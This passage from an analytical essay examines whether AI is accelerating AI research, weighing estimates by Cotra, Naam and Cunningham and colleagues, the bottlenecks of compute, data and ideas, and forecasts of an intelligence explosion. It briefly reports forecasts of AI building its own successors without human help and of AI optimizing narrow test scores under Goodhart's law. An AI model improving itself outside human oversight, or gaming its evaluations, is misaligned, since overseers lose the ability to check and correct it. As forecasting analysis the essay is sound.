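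Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from that doubling to how much faster AI must be making the researchers. She took no part in METR's assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report. She reasons as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If AI doubled the pace of the whole by speeding up only the software, software progress must have become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
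2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she guesses that it is now about 10 times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. A tenfold labour uplift is much more than having ten times as many staff.

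The range in her first step is reasonable if software used to supply between half and two-thirds of the gains in capability. If software's share was $s$ and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress must become $1 + 1/s$ times as fast to double the total pace. That is 3 times as fast for a share of one half, and 2.5 times for two-thirds. If software efficiency was tripling and training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, software's share would be 42%, and its progress would need to become 3.4 times as fast.

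Squaring the result is correct only if labour and experiments are equally important. A 2.5-fold acceleration would need a 3.7-fold uplift if labour had 70% of the weight, and a nearly 16-fold uplift if it had a third. If labour replaced experiments as poorly as in the last column of the table, no uplift would be enough. So if AI did cause most of the acceleration, either computing power isn't such a tight limit at the moment or AI has found ways to get more from each experiment.

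The allowance for harder ideas may be far too small. Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research effort had to triple every year to keep up the old pace of progress. If software improves 2.5 times as fast for six months, it makes 15 months of progress at the old pace, which requires effort to grow by a factor of 3.9. Hiring and new chips would have increased effort by a factor of 1.7 in those six months anyway, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 2.3, as well as the factor of 2.5 needed to reach the faster pace at all. Multiplying the two gives 5.7, and squaring that gives a labour uplift of about 32. After a full year, the required uplift would be about 170, far beyond anything Anthropic's staff have reported.

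If software progress only doubled in speed, and did so only about six months ago, the same calculation gives an uplift of 12, which is closer to 10. But METR's doubling covers a whole year. Ideas may be getting harder to find more slowly than they used to, or AI may have made it possible to make easy improvements that people hadn't had time for. Other causes may also have contributed more than Cotra allows. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, mentions in *Iron Makes Iron* that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but more computing power for experiments would also reduce the uplift needed from AI.

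Cotra makes the larger claim that the acceleration could compound, with each better model speeding up researchers further. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining ideas, and a doubled pace over one year doesn't show that it will. If the required uplift rises as steeply as the calculation above suggests, staff who are ten times as productive today could make slower progress next year unless their tools keep improving very quickly.

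### Naam's weaker loop

Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback is much too weak for an explosion. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to take over more and more of the research, but he doesn't think that replacing the people would eliminate the diminishing returns.

With more sceptical inputs, the formula in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives an answer similar to his, although the paper's 9% is more than half of the required 15%. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity over those 16 points, and labour is half of research effort, each point added about 2%, and the feedback would have to be about 7 times stronger. Even a tenfold uplift would give only 7% per point, so Cotra's figure wouldn't pass the threshold as an average over the period. It could still pass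 if most of the uplift came from the last few points.

Naam bases part of his case on OpenAI's records of its own research. Without help, its models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In July, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was still only about 15 minutes. The AI 2027 scenario, which forecasts a very rapid takeoff, had predicted around 11 hours by then, and extrapolations from benchmark scores gave about 4 hours for one of OpenAI's models. Naam also notes that Anthropic's graph of Claude's role in research shows no case of Claude completing a task fully autonomously.

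Whether an AI succeeds without help is a poor measure of the feedback's strength, though, because a researcher who spends ten minutes fixing a failed attempt may still save a day. Naam admits that OpenAI's tasks and METR's aren't directly comparable and that better data could change his estimate.

### What could stop the acceleration

AI may speed up some parts of research far more than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low ones. Someone who buys the robot gets a lot of apples quickly, but has to climb the tree again once the low ones run out.

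Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Suppose two procedures each use half the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that one a thousand times as efficient, the run still needs slightly more than half the computing power it did before. Some procedures also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip. A spurt could continue if AI then became good at improving the other procedure, so a slowdown in one area wouldn't prove that the overall acceleration had ended.

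Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Past algorithmic progress has helped large runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ stays at 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. The progress may have this pattern only because companies kept buying more chips and looked for algorithms that would suit them. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, researchers might look for different algorithms, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

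A faster supply of chips would loosen these limits. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the software loop as one of several, since AI could also help to design and make its own hardware. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains how this could pay for itself. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run but can do the work of an office worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would attract enormous investment in more chips. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the algorithmic one. But the hardware loop would probably be slower, because factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition can cause further delays. In the United States, at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

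Data could run short too. Cunningham and colleagues review, among others, the argument that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data, such as filtering out bad text. Filtering is largely a one-time gain. AI can probably help make new practice problems for training, but some facts have to be observed, so an AI that works on medicines or materials would have to wait for laboratory results.

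Ideas may get harder to find faster than AI improves. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that this is probably true, with each unit of progress harder to achieve than the last. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects what he calls *Lossy self-improvement*, in which adding agents and computing power also adds friction and repeated work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving, by his account, one of the most famous open problems in 88 hours. But a computer can check a formal proof immediately, so the comparison is less convincing for ideas that need a large training run to test.

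A weak evaluator could end the acceleration less noticeably. AI researchers improve whatever their tests measure, so scores could rise quickly while other abilities lagged behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even fully automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. However, an AI trying only to raise its scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

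### Forecasts and their assumptions

The most alarming forecasts followed METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. The article calls this timeline an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Forecasts this near assume that the feedback keeps getting stronger and that no shortage of computing power, data or ideas interrupts it for long.

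thezvi is somewhat less confident. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says it would surprise him if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His forecast assumes that nobody slows the companies down. He also warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a great deal, as they do in the basic model, where changing $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.4 nearly doubles the time needed for a thousandfold improvement.

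Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help. If $r$ were well below 1, though, each successor could be a smaller improvement than the last.

Forecasts from before the recent acceleration were generally more cautious. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has often written about AI timelines, expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

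An older model by Davidson covered the whole economy and estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. According to a comment on *the ai explosion might never happen*, his median was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The range is wide because little was known about the returns to research, and he allowed for the possibility that the software loop would die out.

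Naam expects progress to be very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he does not expect a sudden explosion. He assumes that returns will keep diminishing unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and says that he could well be underestimating it too.
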